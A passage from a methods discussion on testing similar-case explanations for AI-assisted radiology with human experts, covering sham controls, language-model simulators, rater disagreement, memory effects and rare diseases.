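For the sham comparison, it is safer to show each display to a separate group of radiologists. A radiologist who notices that one set of cases is irrelevant may distrust the next set, even if it is genuine. Researchers might still prefer to show each radiologist several displays, because radiologists are expensive to recruit and comparing each person with themselves usually requires fewer people. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) did this with 85 clinical participants, who each saw 20 chest X-rays in each of four conditions.

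Language models would be cheaper still, but they are poor substitutes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict another model's answers on tests where that model was wrong half the time. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, they scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, and explanations added little. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class 1", the best explanation only revealed which name belonged to which label.

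They recommend including many of the model's errors and a control that shows only the label. The sham cases would serve as that control for human experts. Language models could still help in a pilot, for instance by finding edits that are too easy to predict.

### Disagreement, talking and rare cases

Experts may disagree about what an expert-like explanation is. The three dermatologists who rated explanations for Xu and colleagues reached only fair to moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. Averaging such ratings could hide that some experts reason more from cases than others. Each radiologist should therefore judge how closely an explanation matches her own reasoning, and the researchers can compare this with her unaided judgements. A laboratory test or the patient's later course, where available, is a better standard for the diagnosis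 itself than a panel's opinion.

Asking radiologists to talk through their reasoning may also change it, as may have happened in the study by Chen and colleagues. A radiologist who has to name a similar patient may come up with one she would not otherwise have thought of. The researchers could have a random half of the radiologists work silently and check whether the two groups make different decisions.

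Another problem is that doctors might remember an X-ray when they judge it a second time. In Chen and colleagues' study, people judged every case alone before seeing it again with the AI, and they often didn't recognise the repeats. But doctors may remember images in their own field better, as the experiments with skin slides suggested. The group with no explanation would also see the repeats, so the researchers could subtract the benefit of a second look.

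Rare diseases are the hardest part to test, because an archive may hold only two or three comparable cases, or none. The seven nearest X-rays could then differ so much from the patient's that the true cases look no better than the shams. Researchers could pool archives from several hospitals, though the model might then match X-rays taken on the same machine instead of those showing the same disease. They could also include patients with and without close matches and report the results for each group separately. If true cases helped only when a close match existed, similar-case explanations would be least useful for the patients doctors find hardest to diagnose.
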